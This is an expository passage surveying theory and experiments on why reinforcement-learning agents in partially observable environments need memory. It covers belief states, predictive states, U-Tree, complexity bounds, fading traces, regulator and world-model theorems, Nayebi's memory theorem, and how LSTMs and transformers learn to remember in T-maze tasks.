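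Another kind of summary consists entirely of predictions about future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, then hear a sound from the left". The prediction for a test is the probability that those observations would follow if the agent took those actions. A predictive state is a set of such predictions from which the agent can calculate the prediction for every other test. Any POMDP with finitely many hidden states has a predictive state that needs no more tests than the POMDP has hidden states.

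In the tiger problem, one test is enough. If the tiger is on the left with probability $b$, the probability that listening will produce a sound from the left is

$$p=0.85\,b+0.15\,(1-b)=0.15+0.7\,b.$$

An agent that knows $p$ can recover $b$, so the two numbers contain the same information. A learner can compare $p$ with the sounds it later hears, but it may never observe the hidden state that $b$ refers to.

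In the T-maze, the useful prediction is about a longer test, such as "walk ten squares to the right, turn up and find the reward". This test succeeds with probability 1 after a red signal and 0 after a green one. An agent that keeps this prediction as it walks down the corridor is remembering the signal, even though the prediction is about the future, because nothing it can see in the corridor would let it work the prediction out again.

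### Keeping only the memories that change the return

All these summaries can contain details that have no effect on reward. If a radio plays in the corridor of the T-maze, a belief state over everything in the maze includes which song is on. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, proposed that a learner should add only "utile distinctions" to its memory, meaning those that help it predict its return. In the T-maze, such a learner would store the colour of the signal but not the song.

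McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, describes a later algorithm, U-Tree, that applies the same test to both present and past observations. It works as follows:

1. The agent records every step as an action, an observation and a reward.
2. A tree sorts these steps into groups, which serve as the agent's internal states. Each branching point examines one feature of what the agent observed or did, either now or a certain number of steps ago. At first there is only one group.
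3. The algorithm tries out additional branches and compares the returns that followed the steps on each side.
4. If a statistical test indicates that the returns come from different distributions, the branch becomes permanent.

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane motorway, where the agent steers a car among faster and slower trucks but cannot control the car's speed. The agent sees only what it is looking at, so after checking the left lane and then the right, it has to remember what was on the left. Its reward is -10 for each step when it scrapes a slower truck, -1 for each step when a faster truck honks behind it, and 0.1 otherwise.

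The agent can receive more than 2,500 observations, and in some situations it needs to remember three steps. A fixed window of that length would have $2{,}500^3$ possible contents, or about 16 billion. U-Tree's solution used 143 internal states and earned more reward than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours. The hand-written policy is not a demanding standard, but the small number of states shows that the agent needed to remember little of its recent past to perform reasonably well.

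Under McCallum's criterion, the agent keeps some memories that it does not need in order to act. For example, if two corridors lead to prizes of different sizes and the agent should walk straight ahead in both, remembering which corridor it is in helps it predict its return but does not change its decisions. A learner such as Q-learning may still need such distinctions to find the best policy, as Jong and Stone's two-room example showed.

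The criterion can also miss memories that the agent needs. Suppose a door gives a reward only if two earlier lamps were the same colour, and each lamp is equally likely to be red or green. Neither lamp predicts the return by itself, so testing them one at a time would reject both. U-Tree can find such combinations if it searches several branches ahead, although the number of combinations grows quickly. The agent's behaviour also matters. In the tiger problem, an agent that always listened and never opened a door would receive a reward of −1 at every step whatever it heard, so its experience would give it no reason to remember the sounds.

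### How much memory the best policy needs

Cassandra and colleagues computed policies for a range of small problems, and most of the policies needed no more than 30 internal states. Their largest problem had 23 hidden states and 11 observations, and the policy they found for it needed only four internal states. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a maze McCallum designed to test memory requires only one bit.

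In the worst case, however, the best policy may be too complicated to find or even to write down. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) review the main results in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. When the number of steps is fixed, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems generally take exponential time. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some problems also have no optimal policy that can be described in polynomial length.

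Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed percentage of the best one for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE, which few experts believe. They stress that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many problems without that guarantee.

With no limit on the number of steps, the exact problem is undecidable, even if rewards are discounted. This means no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy's expected return reaches the threshold. Discounting does make approximation possible, because rewards far enough in the future add almost nothing. Given enough time, Cassandra and colleagues' method can therefore get as close to the optimum as the user likes.

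Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, note that restricting the agent to finite memory makes the problem decidable but can make the policy suboptimal. For some tasks, no finite memory is enough for an optimal policy. Suppose the tiger never moves, and at every step the agent hears a free sound and bets on which side the tiger is on. Each correct bet earns 1, but the agent cannot see its winnings and so learns nothing from them. The best policy is to bet on the side with more sounds so far, which requires tracking the difference between the two counts, and that difference can grow without limit.

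An agent whose memory has only ten possible settings cannot follow this policy. There are 11 even-numbered runs of 2 to 22 sounds from the left, so at least two, perhaps those of 6 and 10, must leave the memory in the same setting. If eight sounds from the right follow, the agent should bet on the right after the shorter run and on the left after the longer one. But its memory is the same in both cases, so it bets the same way and is wrong in one of them. The same argument works for a memory of any fixed size, because longer runs can always occur.

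The exact optimum here requires infinite memory, but three bits are enough for almost all of the reward. An agent that counts the difference but stops at 3 in either direction needs only seven settings, and in the long run it bets on the wrong side about 0.3% of the time.

A learner may benefit from more memory than its final policy requires. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) searched for good policies on ten small problems, allowing one to four memory settings in each and up to ten in some. They used three standard search methods that start from random policies and improve them. As expected, more memory raised the value of the best available policy until there was enough for an optimal one. Beyond that point, extra memory still made the searches more likely to find an optimal policy, although each search took longer.

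### When a short window is nearly enough

In the original tiger problem, a window of recent sounds works well if it reaches back to the last time the agent opened a door. Each pair of sounds disagrees with probability $2\times0.85\times0.15=0.255$, which puts the agent back where it started. The agent is therefore still undecided after eight sounds in only $0.255^4$, or 0.4%, of rounds. A window that covers eight sounds and the opening before them is almost as good as a full record. But with this window the agent has to distinguish up to 256 sequences of sounds, whereas a running difference has only five values.

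Golowich and colleagues give a general condition under which old observations stop mattering. They require observations to be informative, in the sense that different beliefs about the hidden state lead the agent to expect noticeably different observations. For a number $\kappa$ greater than 0 and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the condition is

$$\lVert O^{\top}b-O^{\top}b'\rVert_1\ge\kappa\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1.$$

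The right-hand side measures the distance between the beliefs, and the left-hand side measures the distance between the resulting predictions about the next observation. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition with $\kappa=0.5$.

Using only a window amounts to discarding everything before it and treating all states as equally likely at the point where it begins. Golowich and colleagues prove that the agent recovers from this ignorance exponentially fast. If there are $S$ hidden states, the average distance between the belief based on the last $t$ steps and the belief based on the full history is at most

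$$(1-\kappa^4)^t\,S.$$

In the betting version of the tiger problem, $\kappa=0.7$ and $S=2$. After 20 steps the bound is about 0.008, so the probability the agent assigns to either side is off by at most 0.004 on average. No finite memory is optimal for this task, but a window of 20 sounds comes close to optimal.

The bound leads to a planning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if a standard conjecture holds. Their condition doesn't restrict how the state changes, whereas the earlier results they compare it with assumed that every action mixes the states so thoroughly that the distant past loses its influence on the present.

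The T-maze violates the condition. In the corridor, the agent observes the same thing in both layouts, so two completely different beliefs produce identical predictions about the next observation and $\kappa$ is 0. The window then has to reach back to the signal. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and it has to hold for every pair of beliefs. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain intractable if the observations merely distinguish every pair of individual states, because two mixtures of states may still look alike.

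### Fading averages of the past

The memory traces of Eberhard and colleagues are running averages that fade by a factor $\lambda$ at every step, and they can hold a signal for much longer than a window of practical size. They prove that if $\lambda$ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and each possible observation has its own entry in the trace vector, two different finite histories never produce exactly the same trace. An agent with unlimited precision could therefore reconstruct its entire history from the few numbers in its trace.

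No real agent has unlimited precision, and learning a separate response to each of many nearly identical traces would take an enormous amount of experience. Eberhard and colleagues therefore study functions whose output changes only gradually as the trace changes. Under this restriction, traces with $\lambda$ below 1/2 are about as useful as windows and take about as much data to learn from. Traces that fade more slowly can be far better. In a T-maze with a corridor of length $k$ and four possible observations, the complexity of the set of functions a learner has to consider grows like $4^k$ with a window and at most like $k^3$ with a trace. For $k=10$, these are about a million and a thousand, respectively, ignoring constant factors.

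The trace has this advantage because it does not treat every corridor history as a separate case. It also helps when observations are noisy. In one experiment, a marker moved randomly among 1,001 positions, and a learner had to predict the return from a sensor that had 11 possible readings and gave a random one half the time. A trace required 11 learned weights, while a window of three readings required 1,331. The trace's predictions were much more accurate because averaging many readings cancels some of the noise.

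Eberhard and colleagues also trained neural networks to act in the T-maze. Agents that used windows no longer did well when the corridor was long, while agents that received a trace together with the current observation continued to succeed. However, they set the fading rate from the length of the corridor, using $\lambda=(k-1)/k$. With $\lambda=0.9$, which suits a corridor of ten squares, the signal's weight falls below 0.000003 after a hundred steps, compared with about 0.004 when $\lambda=0.99$. An agent that does not know how long it will have to remember must learn a suitable rate or keep several traces with different rates.

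Slow fading also blurs the order of events. With $\lambda=0.99$, an observation from 100 steps ago has only 1% more weight than one from 101 steps ago. If the correct turn depended on whether red came just before or just after green, the agent would have to detect a very small difference. Eberhard and colleagues' theorems concern predicting a fixed policy's return from recorded data, and they do not establish which environments an agent can solve with traces.

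### A bacterium and two patients

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses something similar to a fading average. It swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random direction. Of two bacteria at the same concentration of food, one may be swimming towards more food and the other away from it. The present concentration alone therefore can't determine whether a bacterium should keep going or turn.

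The cell compares the present concentration with that of the last few seconds, because it is too short to get a reliable reading from the difference between its two ends. It tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. A slow chemical change in its receptors records the recent past. This counts as internal memory for the purposes of the argument from reward, because it carries information about the current history and affects what the cell does next. It requires no brain or recollection. The comparison rule came from evolution, so the cell does not have to learn it.

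Research on amnesia provides evidence about a different kind of memory. Reber (2013) describes the usual division of long-term memory into declarative and nondeclarative. Declarative memory is conscious and depends on the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. Nondeclarative memory covers all other forms of learning, including habits. Cherepanov and colleagues use "declarative" differently, to mean memory used within a single episode.

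Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) studied two patients, E.P. and G.P., who had severe amnesia after damage to this region. With training, the patients learned which object in each pair brought a reward, although they were not aware of what they had learned. Their knowledge was inflexible. According to BioEd Online's *humans learn without explicit thought*, they failed when the researchers changed the task, even though they had mastered the same objects in pairs.

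Two patients are a small sample, and earlier evidence was mixed. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task as a measure of habit learning*, note that people with amnesia had often learned such tasks poorly or not at all, while monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobe learned them normally. One explanation is that people usually try to memorise the answers consciously. Squire told BioEd Online that he had expected such efforts to dominate the two patients' performance too.

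The result is good evidence that a person can learn from reward without recollecting the training. In the terms used for artificial agents, the patients' learned parameters changed even though they could not recall the episodes that changed them. The result does not show that the patients could manage without internal memory. Both objects were in view when the patients chose, so a memoryless policy was enough, and people with this kind of amnesia can usually still hold information in mind for a few seconds. To test whether a patient needs internal memory, an experimenter would have to remove the relevant cue before the choice, as the T-maze does.

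## Proofs that high reward forces memory

A belief state gives an agent all the information it needs to act optimally in a POMDP, but this doesn't show that a successful agent must have one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that the belief state is sufficient for prediction and control and that learned memory approximates it, and concludes that "Memory is therefore a theoretical necessity". That conclusion doesn't follow from sufficiency. Every MDP also has a belief state, which puts probability 1 on the state the agent sees, but some memoryless policy is always optimal in an MDP.

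A proof that an agent needs memory has to start from the agent's performance and derive something about what it stores. Researchers have attempted such proofs for more than fifty years.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that controlling a system requires a model of it. They hoped neurophysiologists could use the result to learn what the brain must do.

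In their setting, a regulator takes an action $r$ when the system is in state $s$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. In one of their examples, a hunter adjusts his aim to the flight of a pheasant. The regulator succeeds if the outcome is as predictable as possible, meaning its entropy, $-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, is as low as possible.

Suppose that an optimal regulator, in some state, sometimes takes actions that lead to two different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by shifting probability towards whichever of the two is already more common, so it would not be optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it remains optimal if it uses only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, $r=h(s)$. Conant and Ashby call any such regulator a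 model of the system.

That definition includes regulators that contain no information about the system. For example, if a photographer's darkroom is dark whenever the blind is down, whatever the weather, a regulator that always keeps the blind down makes the outcome perfectly predictable. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that copies its input to its output would also count. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) makes the same objection to a related result from control theory, arguing that both results define "internal model" so permissively that they cover systems that don't use one.

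The theorem doesn't show that a regulator needs memory, because the regulator in the proof has direct access to the system's state when it acts. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models even in their sense, though they consider these "unnecessarily complex".

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep the intuition behind the theorem by restating it as a result about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator. This may be a useful way to describe regulators, but the observer's description need not match anything the regulator stores.

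### Not knowing which game comes next

Wentworth repairs the theorem by separating when information arrives from when the regulator uses it. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary $M$, and then receives more data that determine which "game" it is playing. It then acts using only $M$ and the new data.

For example, suppose an agent listens for the tiger and only afterwards learns which bet is on offer. If the only possible offer is an even bet on the tiger's side, the agent bets on the left whether its probability for the left is 0.85 or 0.97, so it need not remember which. Now suppose it may instead be offered a bet that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left and loses 9 if it is on the right. Accepting is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 0.9. The agent should therefore reject this bet at 0.85 and accept it at 0.97, which it can do only if it has stored something different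 in the two cases.

Wentworth assumes that for any two different beliefs about the system, the best play differs in at least one possible game. An optimal regulator must then store a different summary of its data for each belief. He also assumes that the regulator stores as little information as it can, so it stores the same summary whenever two sets of data lead to the same belief. The summaries then correspond one to one with the possible beliefs.

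The variety of games forces the regulator to remember. The penalty on storage only makes it discard what it doesn't need. Without the penalty, the regulator might store extra details, but it would still have to distinguish all the beliefs. A more serious restriction is that the regulator must be exactly optimal. If it plays one rare game slightly wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and Wentworth doesn't estimate how much reward a regulator loses by merging two beliefs.

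### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues use a variety of goals where Wentworth uses a variety of games, and they allow the agent to make mistakes. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

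Suppose an experimenter wants to infer from an agent's policy the probability $P$ that pressing a lever opens a door. She gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with action L, press the lever 100 times and see the door open at most $r$ times, or begin with action R, press the lever 100 times and see the door open more than $r$ times. A perfect agent begins with the action that goes with the more likely result. As the experimenter raises $r$ from 0 to 100, the agent switches from R to L when $r$ is close to the expected number of openings. If it switches at about 30, then $P$ is about 0.3.

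An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat P$ based on its choices satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.3$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. The same method works for every transition in the environment, so the policy of a sufficiently capable agent contains an approximate model of its world. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy need not provide any information about the transition probabilities if the agent is competent only at goals it must achieve on the next step.

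They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is strong evidence that general competence requires knowledge of the environment, but the knowledge is in the learned parameters. After its first action, the best agent in the lever example keeps returning to the lever and pressing it. It doesn't need to count the openings because it can't influence them. Richens and colleagues leave partially observed environments as an open question. They also note that their theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

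Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state. The theorem holds even if every observation is identical, because the goals refer to the hidden states. An optimal agent must know the transition probability to choose its first action well. After that, it can move entirely at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually make the required transitions. It need not remember any observation, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell. An agent in a POMDP can therefore need a world model without needing a record of what it has seen. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not have to know the underlying world at all.

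### Betting on what happens next

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem about internal memory itself. The theorem covers partially observed environments and agents that randomise their choices, and it requires only that the agent do well on average.

Nayebi's tasks are bets on the kind of test that defines a predictive state. Each test pairs a fixed sequence of actions with an event that may follow, such as "turn up, then see the reward". After some history $h$, the agent receives a test and reports either L or R. The environment then carries out the actions. L wins if the event happens; otherwise R wins. The report doesn't affect the environment.

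Let $p$ be the probability of the event given the history, and let the margin $m=|p-\tfrac12|$ be its distance from an even chance. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of winning is

$$V=\tfrac12+m-2mw.$$

Nayebi measures performance by normalised regret, the share of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up:

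$$\delta=1-\frac{V}{\tfrac12+m}=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the event has a probability of 0.9, the margin is 0.4. An agent that always makes the worse bet wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, so its normalised regret is about 0.89. An agent that flips a coin wins half the time, so its normalised regret is about 0.44.

The fraction $4m/(1+2m)$ increases with the margin, because a wrong bet loses more when the right answer is clearer. For every bet with a margin of at least $g$, therefore,

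$$\delta\ge c(g)\,w,\qquad c(g)=\frac{4g}{1+2g}.$$

The constant $c(g)$ is about 0.33 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.89 for a margin of 0.4, and it approaches 1 as the margin approaches 0.5. An agent with low regret therefore rarely makes the worse bet when the margin is large. If every bet has a margin of at least 0.4 and the agent's average regret is 0.05, it makes the worse bet at most 5.6% of the time.

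Low regret alone does not show that the agent remembers anything, because an agent that always reported L would also have low regret if nearly all the events in the tests were likely. Nayebi therefore compares histories that call for opposite bets.

### The memory theorem

Nayebi defines the agent's memory as any function of its history, $M(h)$, through which the history influences its bets. If two histories produce the same memory, the agent bets on any given test with the same probabilities after either one.

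The evaluation draws pairs of histories, $h$ and $h'$, that end in the same observation, together with a random test. The test separates the pair with margin $g$ if the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+g$ after $h$ and at most $\tfrac12-g$ after $h'$. Let $A$ be the aliased share, meaning the proportion of draws in which the test separates the two histories but the agent's memory is the same after both. The theorem states that the agent's average regret over the paired histories is at least

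$$\frac{A\,c(g)}{2}.$$

The proof has five steps:

1. Take a pair with the same memory and a test that separates it. The agent reports L with the same probability, $x$, after either history.
2. After $h$, L is the better bet, so the agent bets wrongly with probability $1-x$. After $h'$, R is the better bet, so it bets wrongly with probability $x$.
3. These two probabilities add up to 1, whatever $x$ is. The agent can move its mistakes from one history to the other but can't reduce their total.
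4. Both bets have a margin of at least $g$, so each regret is at least $c(g)$ times the probability of a wrong bet. The average of the two regrets is therefore at least $c(g)/2$.
5. This applies to a share $A$ of the draws. Regret is never negative in the others, so the overall average is at least $A\,c(g)/2$.

Suppose the agent merges half of the pairs, and half of the tests separate each merged pair with a margin of 0.4. The aliased share is then 0.25, and the average regret is at least

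$$0.25\times\frac{0.89}{2}\approx0.11.$$

Conversely, if an agent's average regret on these bets is 0.05, its aliased share is at most $2\times0.05/0.89$, or about 11%. The theorem therefore limits how many important distinctions a low-regret agent can lose, but it guarantees that the agent keeps all of them only if its regret is zero.

The bound is exact in a T-maze whose signal shows the wrong colour in one episode out of five. At the junction, the test "turn up and find the reward" succeeds with probability 0.8 after one signal and 0.2 after the other, so the margin is 0.3 and $c(0.3)=0.75$. An agent that forgets the signal merges every such pair, so its regret is at least 0.375. Its actual regret equals this bound, because it wins half its bets when it could win 80% with memory, and $1-0.5/0.8=0.375$.

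Nayebi's assumptions closely match the four premises of the informal argument from reward, including the premise that the history reveals the difference, since each probability is conditional on the history. The formal version adds a limit on how much an agent can forget while still performing at a given level.

### Recognising a change of regime

Nayebi derives a corollary that can serve as a formal statement of context recognition. It labels each history with a hidden regime, such as whether a machine is working or faulty, and considers tests that separate only histories from different regimes. The share of draws in which the regimes differ, the test separates the histories and the agent's memory is nevertheless the same can be at most

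$$\frac{2\bar\delta}{c(g)},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret over the pairs.

Suppose a vending machine delivers a drink on 90% of button presses when working and 10% when faulty, but looks the same either way. A customer who has watched it for a while can tell whether it is working. If the customer's average regret on bets about the next drink is 0.02, then at most 4.5% of draws can be ones where the best bets for the working and faulty machines are opposite but the customer's memory is the same.

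The corollary covers only differences that reverse the best bet. If the faulty machine still delivered a drink 60% of the time, betting on a drink would be right in both regimes, and the customer wouldn't have to notice the fault. This restriction matches the strengthened premise of the informal argument, in which no single action is best in both situations. The corollary is the memory theorem applied to pairs from different regimes, so it adds an interpretation but no new constraint.

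Nayebi goes further and compares variables that track regimes to emotions, which influence attention and behaviour across many tasks. The paper presents this as a claim about how an agent's internal state functions, not about what the agent feels. But the corollary shows only that memory must usually differ between regimes when an important bet depends on the regime. An agent could meet that requirement by keeping a separate record for each type of task, without any single variable that resembles a mood.

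### What fair bets cannot reveal

The better bet between L and R depends only on whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi shows that this leaves out much of what a full predictive state contains. Suppose a machine will display either zeros forever or ones forever, and zeros have a probability of more than one half. For any test, the better bet is L if an unbroken run of zeros counts as the event, and R if it does not. The bets are the same whether the probability of zeros is 0.6 or 0.9, so someone who saw an optimal agent's answers to every possible test could not tell which probability was correct.

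Comparing bets with lotteries can reveal the difference. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If there are ten tickets, with chances from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, a perfect agent prefers betting on the event to six of them when the event's probability is 0.6, and to nine when it is 0.9.

Nayebi proves that if an agent answers such questions with $K$ evenly spaced tickets and its average regret is $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the probabilities estimated from its choices is at most

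$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. With one ticket, the bound is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, so it establishes very little. The range of tickets serves the same purpose as Wentworth's range of games, but Nayebi's result also applies to agents that make mistakes.

The original tiger problem has fixed payoffs, which act much like a single ticket, so the agent may never need to distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.995.

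Nayebi also proves that agents trained for different purposes can end up with equivalent memories, if their regret on the same family of tests approaches zero and they remember nothing beyond what the large-margin bets in those tests require. As in Wentworth's theorem, good performance explains only why the agents remember the important distinctions, and Nayebi assumes that they forget everything else.

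### From bets to ordinary rewards

Nayebi's definition of memory covers every form of internal memory, from a single bit to a transformer that rereads the entire history. The theorem therefore shows only that something in the agent's past, other than its latest observation, affects its choices, not that the agent has a belief state or any other particular mechanism.

The evaluation pairs only histories that end in the same observation, so paired histories cannot differ in any record that the agent can currently see. If the agent has left itself a visible note that gives the correct bet, the two histories end in different observations and the evaluation never pairs them. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent that keeps its records in its surroundings and has no internal memory.

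Nayebi's agent also has to commit to a bet immediately, whereas an ordinary task often lets the agent look again. A kitchen robot that bets on whether a closed drawer contains the ladle has to remember what was inside, but one that only has to fetch the ladle can open the drawer. If opening it takes little time, poor memory hardly reduces the robot's reward.

A more basic limit is that an ordinary reward may never depend on the bets that separate two histories. If a radio plays in the corridor of the T-maze, bets about the song would force an agent to remember it, but the reward at the junction does not. Nayebi acknowledges that "Necessity is task-relative" and that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. Adding bets to a task changes what the agent needs to score well, even though the environment stays the same.

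The paired evaluation also gives both histories equal weight, which an ordinary task may not do. If red appears in 95% of T-maze episodes, an agent that always turns up averages a regret of only 0.05 per episode. In the paired evaluation, the green history counts as much as the red one, so the same agent's regret is 0.5. One can therefore use an agent's regret from an ordinary task in the memory theorem only if the task also weights the histories equally.

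Nayebi's bound on the aliased share is also weaker for rarer types of test. For a type that makes up a fraction $f$ of all tests, the bound is $2\bar\delta/(f\,c(g))$. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.4, this is about 4.5% when the type makes up half the tests. When the type makes up only 1% of them, the formula gives 225%, which places no limit on the share.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for ordinary discounted rewards, without requiring bets. The agent can see its state but not its "domain", a condition that stays fixed throughout an episode and may change the effects of its actions. The paper considers two domains in which every nearly optimal policy is likely to pass through the same visible state, but the good actions in that state are entirely different in each domain.

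Suppose the agent reaches this state at time $t$ with probability at least $\rho$ in both domains, and that choosing a bad action there lowers its expected return from then on by at least $\Delta$. If its total return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in each domain, then the distributions of its memory in the two domains must differ by at least

$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^t\,\Delta},$$

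where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The measure of difference is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

In a T-maze where a moving walkway always brings the agent to the junction at step 10 and the correct turn earns a reward of 1, the best return with $\gamma=0.9$ is about 0.35. If the agent earns at least 90% of this in both layouts, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.035, and the distance between the agent's memory distributions at the junction in the two layouts is at least 0.8. If the agent earns only half the best return in each layout, the bound falls to zero. It should, because an agent that forgets the signal and flips a coin does equally well.

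This result is closer than Nayebi's to the original claim about reward, because the agent only has to perform the task. It does not imply that the agent's memory contains a model of the domain. To prove that one can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate values for a range of additional goals.

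The theorem also requires good performance in each domain separately. An agent that always goes up because the red layout is common earns a high average reward, but the theorem does not apply to it because it earns nothing in the green layout.

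## Whether trained agents learn to remember

The memory theorems show that an agent that already performs well must remember. But training starts with a network that stores nothing useful and adjusts it slightly whenever the rewards favour a change, and these adjustments may never lead the network to remember anything.

### How networks carry the past

A recurrent network carries a fixed-size list of numbers and updates it at every step. One common type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, controls the updates with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its latest input and its own previous output. Each stored number $c$ changes according to

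$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old number to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content to add. The network keeps a memory unchanged when $f_t=1$ and $i_t=0$, and replaces it when $f_t=0$ and $i_t=1$. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design that uses one gate to set both amounts, so adding more new content always means keeping less of the old.

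A transformer keeps its recent inputs instead of compressing them. At each step it computes a weight for every input within its context length and uses the weighted sum. The inputs don't degrade as they age, but a basic transformer loses everything older than its context length.

All these networks can represent the rule "store the colour, then turn accordingly". Learning it is harder. Suppose a very simple agent stores $w$ for a red signal and $-w$ for a green one. The stored number shrinks by a factor $a$ at each of $n$ steps, and at the junction the agent multiplies what is left by $v$ to decide which way to lean. While $v$ and $w$ are small, its chance of turning the right way is roughly

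$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,v\,w\,a^n.$$

If either $v$ or $w$ is zero, changing the other has no effect on the reward, because the agent benefits only if it both stores the colour and uses what it stored. Random starting values keep training off the flat spot at $v=w=0$, but the slope nearby is gentle. With $v=w=0.1$, $a=0.9$ and a corridor of ten steps, the agent turns correctly 50.17% of the time. With 100 steps, its advantage over guessing is about 0.00001 percentage points, which the randomness of the rewards easily hides.

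A forget gate close to 1 largely removes this difficulty. At $a=0.999$, 90% of the stored number survives 100 steps. A transformer avoids the repeated shrinking. If it initially spreads its weights evenly over 100 inputs, the signal gets a weight of 0.01, compared with $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, in the simple agent. Training may therefore find the optimal policy with one architecture but not with another, even when both can represent it.

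### How far back to remember and how far back to assign credit

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes memory length from credit assignment length. A policy's memory length is the number of recent steps on which its choices depend. The credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes for the best action to yield more total reward than the alternatives. For a whole task, it is the longest such delay that an optimal policy encounters. If several policies are optimal, the paper uses the one whose longest delay is shortest.

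A task's memory length and credit assignment length can differ. In a task called Key-to-Door, the agent has to fetch a key, collect apples for a while and then reach a door. Fetching the key is rewarded only at the door, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode. The memory length is short, presumably because the agent should head for the door whether or not it remembers the key.

Ni and colleagues also prove that at least one optimal policy needs to look back no further than is needed to predict the next reward and observation. This upper limit can be very loose. In a version of simulated locomotion that gives all its reward after 1,000 steps, predicting that reward requires the whole episode, but an optimal policy needs only the current observation. In another task, where the agent must keep repeating the first thing it saw, the reward depends on up to 831 steps, but the policy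 needs only two because an agent that answered correctly last time can copy that answer.

To test memory and credit assignment separately, Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes. In the passive maze, the agent sees the signal where it starts, and loses a little reward at each step when it is behind schedule on its way to the junction. Every mistake therefore has an immediate consequence, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active maze, the signal is one square to the left of the start, so the agent has to begin by walking away from the junction, and this is rewarded only at the end. In both mazes, an agent that remembers can earn 1, while the best memoryless policy earns 0.5.

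In the passive maze, transformer agents learned to remember the signal for up to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps and earned less than 0.5. An agent that forgets the signal can still earn 0.5 by walking to the junction and guessing, so the long sequences evidently also interfered with learning to walk down the corridor.

In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformer had enough memory to retain the signal, as the passive maze had shown, and its return was high enough to show that it reached the junction, but it did not learn to go and look at the signal. Transformers did better than LSTMs at credit assignment lengths of around 100, and adding layers helped at that range, but four layers were no better than two.

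This definition of credit assignment counts only the agent's actions. Even in the passive maze, training has to connect the final reward with how the network handled an observation 1,499 steps earlier. A transformer shortens that connection because its weights link the junction directly to the signal. It has no such shortcut for the first step to the left, since the learning algorithm in these mazes, a form of Q-learning, passes value estimates back through the episode one step at a time.

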